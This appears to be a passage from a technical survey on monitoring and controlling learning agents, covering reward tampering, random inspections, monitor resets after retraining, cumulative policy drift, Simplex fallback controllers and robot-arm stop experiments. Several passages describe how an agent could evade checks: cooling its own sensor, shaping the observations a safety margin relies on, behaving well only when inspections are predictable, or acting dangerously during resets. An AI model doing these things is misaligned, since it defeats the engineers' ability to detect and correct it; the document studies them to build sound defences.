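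Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal diagrams to analyse such incentives. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that computes the penalty, from tampering with its input, such as cooling the thermometer. To remove the incentive to rewrite the program, they propose that the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a plan gains nothing by replacing that function. For tampering with inputs, one of their proposals is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the true state instead of its observations. Cooling the thermometer would then earn the agent nothing, as long as its beliefs are accurate and the engineer can express the goal in terms of them.

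An agent may also learn to influence its data even when its own objective gives it no reason to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a small game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. One action raises the reward now and lowers it at the next step, while the other does the opposite. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate reward counted and they should have learned the first action. They were trained with *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the low scorers with copies of the high scorers. In some settings, the learners came to choose the second action, because those that had given up reward earlier were in better situations, scored higher and were copied.

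In a simulated recommender system, strong versions of this outer training also improved their scores partly by changing the users. To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues regularly moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence affected other learners' data. This removed the effect in their tests, but it requires many parallel copies of the environment, which a single deployed agent does not have.

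### Weighing the remedies

**Sensors outside the agent's reach.** Suppose the engineer adds a thermometer that the agent cannot cool, with an error of at most half a degree. A reading within 1 degree of target now guarantees that the true deviation is at most 1.5 degrees, rather than 3. If the original thermometer reads more than half a degree below the new one, something has cooled it. Adding such a sensor is the only available remedy that provides the information a monitor lacks when safe and unsafe histories look alike. But it is hard to establish that a sensor is out of reach, since an agent that cools the air around both thermometers distorts both readings.

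An engineer can measure the true state accurately at random steps, since doing so at every step may be too expensive. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of inspection, a dangerous period of 300 steps escapes inspection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 1,000 random inspections, the observed share of time outside C is within about 4 percentage points of the true share, with 95 per cent confidence. The agent cannot affect this result by altering the ordinary readings, because the inspections do not use them. But the agent must be unable to tell when an inspection is coming, or it could behave well only then. Inspections also reveal the current reading error, so the engineer can update e after the policy changes.

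A margin protects against errors up to a known size. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a rule that permits an AI agent's action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimated bound on unobserved risk by a fixed amount. The paper presents the rule as a design principle and leaves its empirical evaluation to later work. The estimates come from the agent's observed behaviour, so an agent that shapes its observations can also shape the margin. Marín and Chaudhary partly address this by allowing thresholds to tighten but never to relax, which prevents an attacker from gradually raising the level of risk the system accepts. They say they prefer false positives to missed dangers, but the penalties they report for tuning the thresholds are 2 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative, which seems to favour the reverse.

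If alarms do not affect the reward, training does not directly reward policies for avoiding them. Engineers may still select for policies that avoid alarms by discarding those that set them off. Suppose that 10 per cent of candidate policies are unsafe and that a monitor flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the safe ones. About 2.3 per cent of the policies that pass are then unsafe. This is a large improvement, but if the monitor misses the same policies every time, running it again will not find the unsafe ones that remain. To estimate how many remain, the engineers need a test that was not used in the selection, such as random inspections of the true state.

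## When retraining resets the agent or the monitor

When engineers replace an unsafe or outdated policy, they interrupt the run that the potential V describes. V may jump, the monitor may lose its evidence, or V may begin to measure something else. The bounds for an uninterrupted run need a separate correction for each of these events.

### What a reset can change

Four different things can go back to an earlier or a new starting point:

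| What changes | Example in the cooling system | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory or other internal state | The agent loses its record of recent temperatures | The extended state follows the same law, but V may jump |
| The agent's parameters | An engineer installs a new cooling rule | The drift condition may fail under the new policy, even if V does not jump |
| The monitor's evidence | The score returns to 1 | The drift condition stays as true or false as before, but old evidence disappears and each new start risks another false alarm |
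| The anchor, the reference from which V measures distance | An engineer declares the current policy to be the new reference | V falls although nothing in the system has improved |

Restoring an agent's old parameters brings back the system's old dynamics but not its earlier state. If a bad policy has heated a room by 8 degrees, the restored policy starts in that warmer room.

In *MMLA*, Zou and Donz (2026) propose an architecture that keeps an agent's memory and its adaptable policy parameters in separate stores, each with its own reset and rollback. An engineer could then erase a false memory and know that the parameters had not changed. Their controlled tests support some components, but Zou and Donz say the benefit of the complete system remains unproven.

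### The jump budget

Let J be the average rise in V at a retraining, and suppose the agent retrains every τ steps. If retraining also replaces the potential, the rise is the new potential's value just after retraining minus the old potential's value just before. In the two-policy example, this rise is 16.

Over T steps there are T/τ retrainings. If the drift condition holds at every ordinary step, adding up all the changes gives

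E[V_T] ≤ V_0 − ε·E[N] + b·(T − E[N]) + J·T/τ,

where N is again the number of steps outside the target set C. Since V_T cannot be negative, the long-run share of time outside C is at most

(b + J/τ)/(ε + b).

Each retraining thus adds at most J/(ε + b) steps outside C.

In the cooling example, suppose that the cooling stops during each update and the room drifts from its target to 2.24 degrees away. The jump is then 0.05, and the bound allows about 26 extra steps outside C per retraining. In fact, the room needs only about 8 steps to return to within 1 degree. The table also gives the bound for J = 1, the largest possible jump:

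| Steps between retrainings | Bound for J = 0.05 | Approximate true share for J = 0.05 | Bound for J = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 0.8% | 57.9% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 8% | vacuous |
| 28 | 99.2% | 29% | vacuous |

With J = 0.05, the bound is vacuous if retrainings are less than J/ε, or about 28 steps, apart.

The last column can be calculated only because V is bounded. No jump can exceed V_max, so an engineer can budget for retrainings without knowing how far they will move the system. In this example, retrainings must be more than 1/0.0018, or about 556, steps apart. The drift condition must still hold under the new policy, starting from whatever state the retraining leaves the system in. Because x²/100 is capped, the calculation also assumes that no retraining leaves the room more than 11 degrees off target.

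The intervals between retrainings need not be equal. If there are at most N₀ + T/τ retrainings in T steps, as under an average dwell-time condition, then N₀ allows for bursts of retraining. It adds J·N₀/T to the numerator, and this term shrinks as T grows.

Some systems already enforce such spacing. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides when to recalibrate, retrain or roll back a deployed model. It imposes a *cooldown*, a minimum time between two retrainings or two rollbacks. The paper justifies cooldowns on the grounds that training, approval and validation take time, but a cooldown also guarantees a value of τ for the jump budget.

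### Exit risks add up

Safety bounds behave differently. Suppose V is at least 1 on unsafe states and does not rise on average between retrainings. If we freeze each run when it becomes unsafe, as before, then after R retrainings

P(unsafe) ≤ V_0 + R·J.

With V_0 = 0 and J = 0.01, each retraining adds 0.01 to the bound, which becomes vacuous after 100 retrainings. With J = 0.05, this takes only 20. The interval τ between retrainings does not appear in the bound, so retraining less often helps only by reducing the number of retrainings in a given time.

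In the time-share bound, the fall of V outside C offsets the jumps, but a later fall cannot offset an exit. If a retraining raises V from 0 to 0.05, V may reach 1 in up to 5 per cent of runs, even if it later returns to 0 in most runs.

Adding the risks of each period gives a slightly pessimistic bound. If every period starts with V at most 0.01, whatever happened earlier, each period has at most a 1 per cent chance of an exit. The chance of no exit in 100 periods is then at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the chance of an exit is at most about 63 per cent, compared with the 100 per cent bound from adding the risks. After 500 periods, the tighter bound rises to 99.3 per cent.

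A guarantee that covers an unlimited number of retrainings requires the risks from all the periods to have a finite sum. For example, if the r-th period starts with V at most 0.01/(r(r + 1)), the total risk is at most 1 per cent. The tenth period must then start with V below about 0.00009. If the potential is x²/100, the state must start that period within a tenth of a degree of the target, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise in a single step. An engineer must therefore keep making retraining safer or eventually stop it.

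A steeper potential can greatly reduce how much each known jump adds to the exit bound. The displacement of 2.24 degrees has a potential of 0.05 under x²/100, but only about 10⁻²⁰⁶ under the exponential potential from the earlier comparison. Under the Gaussian noise model, the bound could then allow a vast number of such retrainings. A steeper potential does not help with unknown retrainings, because a jump to V_max = 1 may itself be an exit.

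### Impulsive and hybrid systems

Control theorists call a system *impulsive* if it evolves continuously except for sudden jumps. Impulsive systems are a kind of *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete events. Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel developed a general Lyapunov theory for hybrid systems.

The jump budget adds a fixed amount to V at each retraining. Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel, in *Lyapunov Conditions for the Input-to-State Stability of Impulsive Systems*, consider jumps that multiply V instead. Without outside disturbances, their condition requires V to fall at a rate of at least cV between jumps and to grow by at most a factor of e^|d| at each jump. The system is stable if the average time between jumps exceeds

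|d|/c.

This is the average dwell-time rule applied to jumps instead of policy switches. In the noise-free room, the good policy multiplies x²/100 by 0.81 per step, so c is about 0.21. If each retraining doubles V, then |d| is ln 2, about 0.69, and retrainings must be more than 3.3 steps apart on average.

This interval is much shorter than the 28 steps in the table because the jump is proportional to V, so a room at its target would not move. If an update instead always displaces the room by 2 degrees, Hespanha and colleagues would treat the displacement as an outside input. They prove *input-to-state stability*, which means the effect of the starting state fades and the state then stays within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the inputs. Some states within that distance may still be unsafe.

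Resets can also stabilise a system whose policy is bad, if each reset lowers V and they come often enough to offset its growth in between. The bad policy x' = 1.05x multiplies V by 1.1025 at each step, an exponential growth rate of about 0.098. Resets that halve V offset this growth if they occur at least once every 7 steps on average.

If V falls both between jumps and at them, the system is stable for any jump timing, provided that V is the same function in both cases. Hespanha and colleagues point out that a system can have unbounded solutions even when its continuous motion and its jumps are each stable in isolation. Switching between two safe policies carries the same danger. *Input-to-state stability of nonlinear impulsive systems* (2012) covers potentials that do not fall in proportion to their value and requires a fixed minimum time between jumps.

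### Restarting the evidence

Cao and colleagues reset the monitor's score to 1 at the start of each episode, so their limit α on false alarms applies to each episode separately. With α = 5 per cent and valid certificates throughout, the monitor may raise up to five false alarms per 100 episodes on average. This rate is acceptable if an alarm only ends one episode, but not if it shuts down a factory.

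Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes to limit the probability of any false alarm over the whole series. If episode r receives α/2^r, the shares add up to at most α, and the alarm threshold for that episode becomes 2^r/α. With α = 0.05, the threshold at the tenth episode is 20,480, compared with 20 if α is not divided.

A slower schedule comes from Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a framework in which a system adopts a change to itself only after a statistical test shows an improvement. They limit the chance of ever adopting a change that does not improve the system. One of their schedules gives the k-th test a share of α/(k(k + 1)), which also adds up to α. If the number of episodes is known in advance, equal shares are simpler. The thresholds for α = 5 per cent are:

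| Episode | α/2^r | α/(r(r + 1)) | α/100, for 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³¹ | 202,000 | 2,000 |

Because the score grows exponentially during a steady violation, a threshold of 20,480 takes about 3.3 times as long to reach as one of 20. By the hundredth episode, the halving schedule's threshold takes 24 times as long to reach, and the slower schedule's about 4 times. This delay matters when episodes are short. On Cao and colleagues' faulty System 3, the evidence already took about 300 of the 400 available steps to reach its threshold, so it usually wouldn't reach one a thousand times higher in time.

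Wu and colleagues calculated a similar loss for their tests. A test with at most 512 observations detected a small real improvement 28.7 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, but only 4.6 per cent at the level for the tenth test. A better test could recover some of this loss, but no test with the same data and level could detect the improvement more than 14.6 per cent of the time.

A bounded potential can make later alarms impossible. If every episode starts with the room 1 degree off target, the score V_t/V_0 can never exceed 100, but the halving schedule sets thresholds of 40, 80 and 160 for the first three episodes. From the third episode on, the monitor cannot raise an alarm, even if the room becomes unsafe.

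Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose each test's data are at most B times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement. A test with false-acceptance level α_k then accepts a good change with probability at most B·α_k. Since the levels α_k have a finite sum, the expected number of acceptances over an unlimited run is also finite. The same argument applies to alarms, so a monitor with these restrictions eventually stops detecting even certificates that are always wrong. Collecting more evidence in later episodes avoids this limit.

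The schedule also requires a reliable record of the episode number. If the program crashes and restarts at episode 1, it allocates the same false-alarm budget again, and after ten restarts the total false-alarm probability may approach 10α. Wu and colleagues therefore record each test's share of the budget before looking at its data, and they also count interrupted tests.

A weaker guarantee covers only recent episodes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so a test's share of that limit becomes available again once the test leaves the window. To guarantee at most α expected false alarms in any 15 consecutive episodes, a monitor would use a threshold of 300 in every episode, but the total number of false alarms over an unlimited run would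 have no limit.

### Carrying evidence across a reset

The monitor can also keep its score through a reset. It places no bet on that step, so the score is multiplied by 1 and the jump has no effect. Betting resumes on the next step. The score remains a non-negative supermartingale as long as the drift condition holds on every other step, so a constant threshold of 20 limits the false-alarm probability to 5 per cent over the entire run.

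The monitor must receive notice of a reset before it reads the new value of V. Otherwise, an engineer could see that a bet had lost and declare a reset to cancel the loss, and the false-alarm bound would fail. The running sums used to choose the monitor's bets are also best kept free of the jump. If they included a jump from 0 to 0.05, Cao and colleagues' rule would bet heavily on a further rise. The good policy would then lower V to about 0.041, and the monitor would lose 19 per cent of its capital on that step alone.

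This method does not check the jump itself. If every retraining shifts the room's temperature by several degrees and the policy then brings it back, the monitor bets only while V is falling. Worse, an agent that chooses when to reset could make its dangerous moves during resets.

A second bet can check the jumps. Suppose the jump budget allows an average rise of at most J, given the past. If V rises by j at a retraining, the monitor multiplies its score by

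1 + λ(j − J),

where λ is at most 1/(V + J) to keep the factor from becoming negative. While the budget holds, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the monitor can include it in the same score without raising α. With J = 0.05, λ = 10 and V near zero before each retraining, jumps of 0.1 multiply the score by 1.5 each time. The score grows from 1 to above 20 after eight retrainings. At 1,000 steps between retrainings, this takes about 8,000 steps.

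Carried evidence also means something different once the policy has changed. Suppose the old policy violated its certificate and the score reached 15 before engineers replaced it. A run of bad luck under the new policy would then trigger an alarm if it multiplied the score by just 1.33. The alarm would correctly indicate that some certificate in the series was wrong, but not that the current one is. Carrying the score over therefore makes most sense when the policy and potential stay the same, for example after the agent loses its memory. For a new policy with its own certificate, a fresh score is easier to interpret.

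An engineer can also combine the two methods. Starting episode r with a score of 1 and a threshold of 2^r/α is equivalent to starting with a score of 1/2^r and a threshold of 1/α. The monitor can therefore keep all the old scores, start a new one at each reset, and compare their total with 1/α. The starting amounts add up to at most 1, so the false-alarm bound still holds. The total reaches 1/α by the time any one score does, and sometimes earlier.

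### How small approved changes add up

Some potentials measure how far an agent has moved from an approved policy, called the anchor. If every approved update becomes the new anchor, the potential V resets to zero each time. A limit on V then restricts each update but not the total change.

A common measure of change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). For two policies that give action i the probabilities p_i and q_i, it is the sum of p_i·ln(p_i/q_i), which is zero when the policies agree. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between them by at most

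√(KL/2).

Each update can change the probability of an event by at most √(KL/2). In the worst case these changes add up, so after several updates the probability has changed by at most the sum of the √(KL/2) terms. An update with a KL of 0.0002 can change a probability by at most √0.0001, or 1 percentage point. After 100 such updates, the bound is 100 percentage points, which no longer rules out any change.

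The worst case is close to this bound. Suppose the approved policy opens a vent 1 per cent of the time at a certain temperature, and every update raises that probability. With a KL of 0.0002 per update, the agent can be opening the vent 99 per cent of the time after about 137 updates. If the updates instead raised or lowered the probability at random, 100 of them would typically change a probability of one half by about 10 percentage points.

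Adding up the KL values themselves would underestimate the change. Ten updates with a KL of 0.0002 each add up to 0.002, but if together they move a probability from 50 to 60 per cent, the KL between the first policy and the last is about 0.02. The square roots are necessary because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change.

It also matters whether the KL covers one decision or a whole episode. If each decision contributes 0.0002, a 100-decision episode has a KL of 0.02, and the probability of an event that depends on the whole episode may change by up to 10 percentage points after a single update.

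### Fixed and moving anchors

A fixed anchor prevents this accumulation. If the current policy must stay within a KL of 0.02 of the original, no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points, however many updates there are. But the limit also restricts good changes. If the original policy opens the vent 1 per cent of the time and opening it half the time would be safer, the agent can raise that to only about 4.4 per cent.

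The same conflict arises in training language models. Training methods often subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the model's KL divergence from a reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this penalty may dominate in long training runs, making updates progressively smaller. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimiser.

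*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for such resets. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model limits improvement, while a weak one may let the model lose *coverage*, meaning it stops giving enough probability to the best responses. With periodic resets, the model can keep its coverage and reach the policy with the highest reward, if each stage of training is solved accurately enough. But if the reward omits some danger, resetting the reference lets the model move towards that danger with no limit on the total distance.

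Feng and colleagues studied the corresponding problem, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*, in medical software. A regulator might approve a new diagnostic model if it is at most slightly worse than the current one on any measure and better on at least one. After many such approvals, the model may be worse than the original on every measure.

They simulated several approval rules for models with two measures, sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). The tolerated loss on each was 5 percentage points. The proposed models declined gradually, alternately improved and declined, or improved by a large amount each time. For sensitivity, the average results over 50 simulations were:

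| New model must be acceptable compared with | Gradual decline, final value | Improvement and decline, final value | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| The latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All earlier approved models | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

The moving anchor lost 7 points during the gradual decline. The fixed anchor prevented most of that loss, but it let the software lose earlier improvements, because a declining model could still compare well with the first one. Comparing each candidate with all earlier approved models avoided both problems, but this rule approved large improvements more slowly, partly because it used stricter statistical tests.

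This remedy depends on measures for which higher is always better. If V is a distance, keeping the policy close to all earlier anchors restricts it even more than a fixed anchor would, because the original anchor is one of them. If V instead measures danger directly, the engineer can hold every new policy to the lowest danger reached so far and still let it change in other ways.

Another remedy is to accept only updates that raise the same overall score, so that no series of accepted updates can lower it. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, accepting any change that looked better in a quick test led to at least one mistake in 76.5 per cent of runs. Their stricter rule led to none in 2,000 runs, but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Requiring a higher score would also rule out changes that make the system safer without raising the score.

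*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows more updates by tolerating a small loss ε relative to the current version, and limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose more than ε. In tests with language-model agents that revised their own prompts, memory and tools, 2.78 per cent of accepted updates were inferior, compared with 45.59 per cent when the agent accepted every update that scored higher. But this limit does not by itself prevent small losses from adding up. If ε is 1 percentage point, 20 accepted updates that each lose 0.9 points would lower the score by 18 points without violating the limit.

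An engineer who uses a moving anchor can keep a running total of √(KL/2) since the last full evaluation and stop updating when it reaches a limit. With a limit of 0.2 and a KL of 0.0002 per update, this allows 20 updates. A new evaluation of the current policy then justifies resetting the total to zero, because the engineer no longer relies on its closeness to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for medical software, with automatic approvals between comprehensive expert reviews every couple of years.

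## What happens after an alarm

A timely alarm may not prevent an accident. If the cooling system breaks down completely, the room may become unsafe however early the alarm sounds. Lamaakal and colleagues write that "alarms are not actions", because an alarm doesn't specify whether to recalibrate, retrain or roll back. To certify safety, an engineer must show that some response will still work from the state the system is in when the response begins.

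### The recoverable region

A *fallback controller* is a simple, trusted policy that takes over after an alarm. Let V_F be a potential for the system under the fallback. The *recoverable region* is the set of states where V_F ≤ c, with c chosen so that the region contains no unsafe states and the system never leaves it under the fallback. If the system is in this region when the fallback takes over, it stays safe as long as the fallback stays in control.

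The engineer needs to know only one thing about the learned policy, which is how far it can move the system before the next check. Suppose V_F can rise by at most m between two checks, whatever the agent does. The monitor must then hand over control as soon as

V_F + m > c.

If this inequality doesn't hold, V_F will still be at most c at the next check, and the fallback can safely take over then.

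In the cooling example, suppose the equipment can heat or cool the room by at most 1 degree per step, no disturbance exceeds half a degree, and the fallback is the good policy. From anywhere within 10 degrees of the target, the fallback keeps the next deviation below 9.5 degrees, so the whole safe range is recoverable. A faulty agent can push the room at most 1.5 degrees further from the target per step. A monitor that checks at every step must therefore switch to the fallback at 8.5 degrees. If it checks every four steps, it must switch at 4 degrees, and if it checks every seven steps, it can never let the agent run. The interval includes any delay in starting the fallback.

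With Gaussian noise, no region is certain to be recoverable, but the exit bound still applies, starting from the value of V_F at the switch. With x²/100 as the potential, a switch at 8.5 degrees gives a bound of at least 72 per cent. To keep the bound below 5 per cent, the switch must happen within about 2.2 degrees of the target, although the true risk at that distance is negligible.

Control can return to the agent once the room is closer to its target. With bounded disturbances, this switching needs no minimum dwell time, unlike the switching between two safe policies in the earlier example. V_F stays at or below c under both controllers, so the system never leaves the recoverable region. Engineers usually leave a gap between the thresholds for taking and returning control, to prevent rapid switching. If the fallback takes over at 8.5 degrees and returns control at 6, it needs at most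 12 steps to bring the room back.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture to replace control software while a machine was running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that refused to install a proven process improvement. The software change was simple, but the previous attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

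The standard protection against computer failure was to run copies of the same program on several machines and follow the majority. This does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains them. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the whole system fails.

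Simplex instead uses *analytic redundancy*, in which two controllers may give different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which can replace the pressurised air system without being equivalent to it. They divide the machine's states into operational states, mishap states that cause damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

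Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes a similar arrangement, in which a new controller takes control while a monitor checks its output and the resulting state of the machine. If the monitor finds a fault, another controller takes over, if necessary the safety controller. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presented the idea of switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

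### How an ellipsoid decides when to switch

For a linear system under a linear fallback, the potential is V_F = xᵀPx, and its level sets are ellipsoids. A typical safety limit has the form aᵀx ≤ 1, where a is a fixed vector. The largest value of aᵀx on the ellipsoid V_F ≤ c is √(c·aᵀP⁻¹a), so the ellipsoid lies within the limit if this value is at most 1. The engineer chooses the largest ellipsoid that lies within every limit.

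For example, suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of its starting point. Let p be its position in metres and v its speed in metres per second. The fallback gives the cart an acceleration of −p − v. The potential

V_F = 3p² + 2pv + 2v²

then falls at a rate of 2p² + 2v². The formula above gives √(2c/5) as the largest position on the ellipse, so c = 2.5 keeps the cart within its limit.

Suppose the cart is at 0.8 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second. If it is moving outwards, V_F is 3.22 and the cart is outside the ellipse. If it is moving inwards, V_F is 1.62 and the cart is well inside. A rule based on position alone would treat these two cases alike. The ellipse is also conservative, since the fallback would stop the outward-moving cart at about 0.91 metres.

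### Damage to the machine or the monitor

The recoverable region depends on a model of the machine, and damage can make that model wrong. If a broken window warms the room by 1.2 degrees per step and the equipment can cool it by only 1 degree per step, the temperature keeps rising and no state is recoverable. An alarm from an evidence process therefore also casts doubt on the fallback's recoverable region, which may depend on the same outdated assumptions as the certificate.

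*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to cover physical damage, such as a worn wheel that increases a cart's friction. Its monitor estimates the difference between the machine's actual motion and the model's prediction. A robust fallback takes control if this difference exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the recoverable region. The estimate is a smoothed version of the true difference, and bad commands from the main controller cannot distort it. Engineers calculate the recoverable region in advance, with an allowance for damage. This requires a known limit on the effects of damage, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators.

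The program that performs the switch can also fail. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) considers machine-learning controllers that keep changing while they run. An *enforcer* checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The engineer verifies that the system will remain in the Lyapunov region after any misbehaviour between two checks, and that the enforcer's response will keep it there. The enforcer runs in protected memory so that the learned controller cannot corrupt it. A separate trusted timer triggers a safe action if the controller misses its deadline.

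### Fallbacks for software agents

After an alarm, a classifier can decline to answer or refer the case to a person. Lamaakal and colleagues use this fallback. Their program compares the classifier's answers with the correct ones for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. The classifier may answer only while this bound is below a chosen limit.

An evidence process lets the system run until there is enough evidence of a violation, but here the system may run only while there is enough evidence that it is safe. A shortage of data therefore leads to the fallback, though this also makes needless referrals more common. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the observed error rate is 5 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single check needs about 600 labelled cases to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, and a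 guarantee that holds at every check needs more.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose several fallbacks for agents built on language models. One layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions, a second checks whether the agent may act in its current surroundings, and a third monitors its movements. If the second check fails, the system can block part of the plan, restrict the agent's autonomy, hand control to a person or enter a *minimal risk condition*. In their example, a care robot must skip one room because a clinical procedure is under way, but can still visit the others. Their position paper only sketches this architecture.

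### Stopping a robot arm at the alarm

Cao and colleagues tested an automatic stop on a simulated robot arm. A *vision-language-action policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm. The three tasks were to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. For each task, they trained a barrier function on 20 fault-free runs and 120 constructed unsafe states, then kept it fixed.

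The experiment used six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone, in which small commands had no effect. The last two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Each fault was tested from ten starting positions in each of three tasks, which gave 30 runs per fault and 180 in total. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. At an alarm, the robot set its movement command to zero and locked its joints. The monitor used the impatient setting, which allows more false alarms, because a missed exit can have serious consequences.

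| Fault (30 runs each) | Alarms | Exits, no stop | Exits, with stop | Tasks done, no stop | Tasks done, with stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° and dead zone | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force 10 N | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Force 25 N | 24 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All faults | 137 | 83 | 19 | 12 | 10 |

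The stop reduced the share of unsafe runs from 46.11 to 10.56 per cent. When an alarm preceded an exit, the median warning time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. In 30 runs without faults, the monitor raised no alarms, and the policy completed 26 of them.

The monitor had an unusually good fallback in this test. Once the brakes lock the joints, the arm stays where it is, so nearly every position in the workspace is recoverable. None of the six faults affected the brakes.

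Most of the remaining exits happened too quickly for the monitor. They were most common in the drawer task under the 25-newton force and in the bowl task under the two larger rotations, where the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. The alarm threshold was still about 4 at that point, so the score had to grow fourfold in 35 steps to trigger an alarm. The monitor also places no bets until the potential has risen, which uses up some of that time.

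Switching from the constant threshold to a more patient one raised the share of runs that were unsafe despite the stop from 22.22 to 36.11 per cent. A switching rule based on the arm's position and speed could help with the fast exits, because it does not need to accumulate evidence first. It would hand over control whenever the arm might otherwise reach the edge of the workspace before the brakes could stop it. An engineer could run this rule alongside the evidence process, which can detect a slower fault while the arm is still far from the edge.

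In another test, Cao and colleagues used the simulated System 3, whose neural network certificate was invalid from the start. Ending the simulation at the alarm reduced unsafe runs from 42.88 to 22.69 per cent. A real system might keep moving after an alarm, so this result assumes a fallback that works immediately.

### Updating the policy after the stop

A stopped arm is safe but does not finish its task. After the fallback has taken over, *Neural Simplex* designs retrain the neural controller so that it can later resume control. Cao and colleagues used a simpler update that left the neural network unchanged and corrected its commands.

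They first used the fault-free runs to fit a linear model of how a command u moves the hand. Its main terms are a matrix G₀, which multiplies the command, and a constant offset c₀. After a fault, they fitted a new matrix G and offset c to data from three additional runs, each of which ended at an alarm or an exit. If the policy proposes u, the corrected command is

G⁻¹(G₀u − (c − c₀)).

This command should move the hand as u would have before the fault. For example, a 180-degree rotation reverses every movement, so G = −G₀ and the correction sends −u. A constant force mainly changes the offset, and the correction pushes against that force.

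After the update, only one of the 180 runs (0.56 per cent) was unsafe. The policy completed 56.11 per cent of the tasks, compared with 6.67 per cent before the update and 87 per cent without faults. Alarms fell from 76.11 to 18.33 per cent of runs. These are large improvements, but the faults were of a kind that a linear correction can largely undo, and such a correction would not help a policy that mistakes the bowl for the plate.

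Early alarms also left less data for the update. In the bowl task under the two larger rotations, the impatient monitor stopped the additional runs after 23 to 38 steps, and the updated policy succeeded in only 1 of 20 test runs. With the constant threshold, the additional runs were longer and the policy succeeded in 16 of 20. But more data did not always help. Under the 90-degree rotation, the patient threshold provided more than three times as much data as the impatient one, yet successes in the bowl task fell from 10 of 10 to 8 of 10.

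For System 3, Cao and colleagues retrained both the policy and the barrier function. Unsafe runs fell from 42.88 to 0.04 per cent, and the alarms stopped. The fall in unsafe runs is stronger evidence than the lack of alarms, because retraining directly penalises violations of the condition that the monitor tests. For the disturbed System 2, they retrained only the barrier function, which removed the alarms without changing the system's behaviour. This was reasonable because the system had never left its safe set, but a new barrier function alone would not have made an unsafe system safe.

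### Repair from recorded violations

Yu and colleagues use alarms only to improve the next version of a controller, and assume no fallback. Their monitor observes 1,000 simulated flights of the delivery drone described earlier and records every state that triggers an alarm. The learner then retrains the policy and the barrier function on these states. They compare this with a simpler method that monitors only the policy and records states in which the drone is already unsafe.

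The table shows the results, averaged over 50 further flights. The last column gives the share of time the barrier function met its condition on the rate of change. The three PredPM rows use different warning thresholds.

| Method | States recorded | Time outside the unsafe set | Rate condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Policy monitored alone | 878 | 96.61% | – |
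| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, first setting | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |
| PredPM, second setting | 355 | 98.67% | 90.12% |
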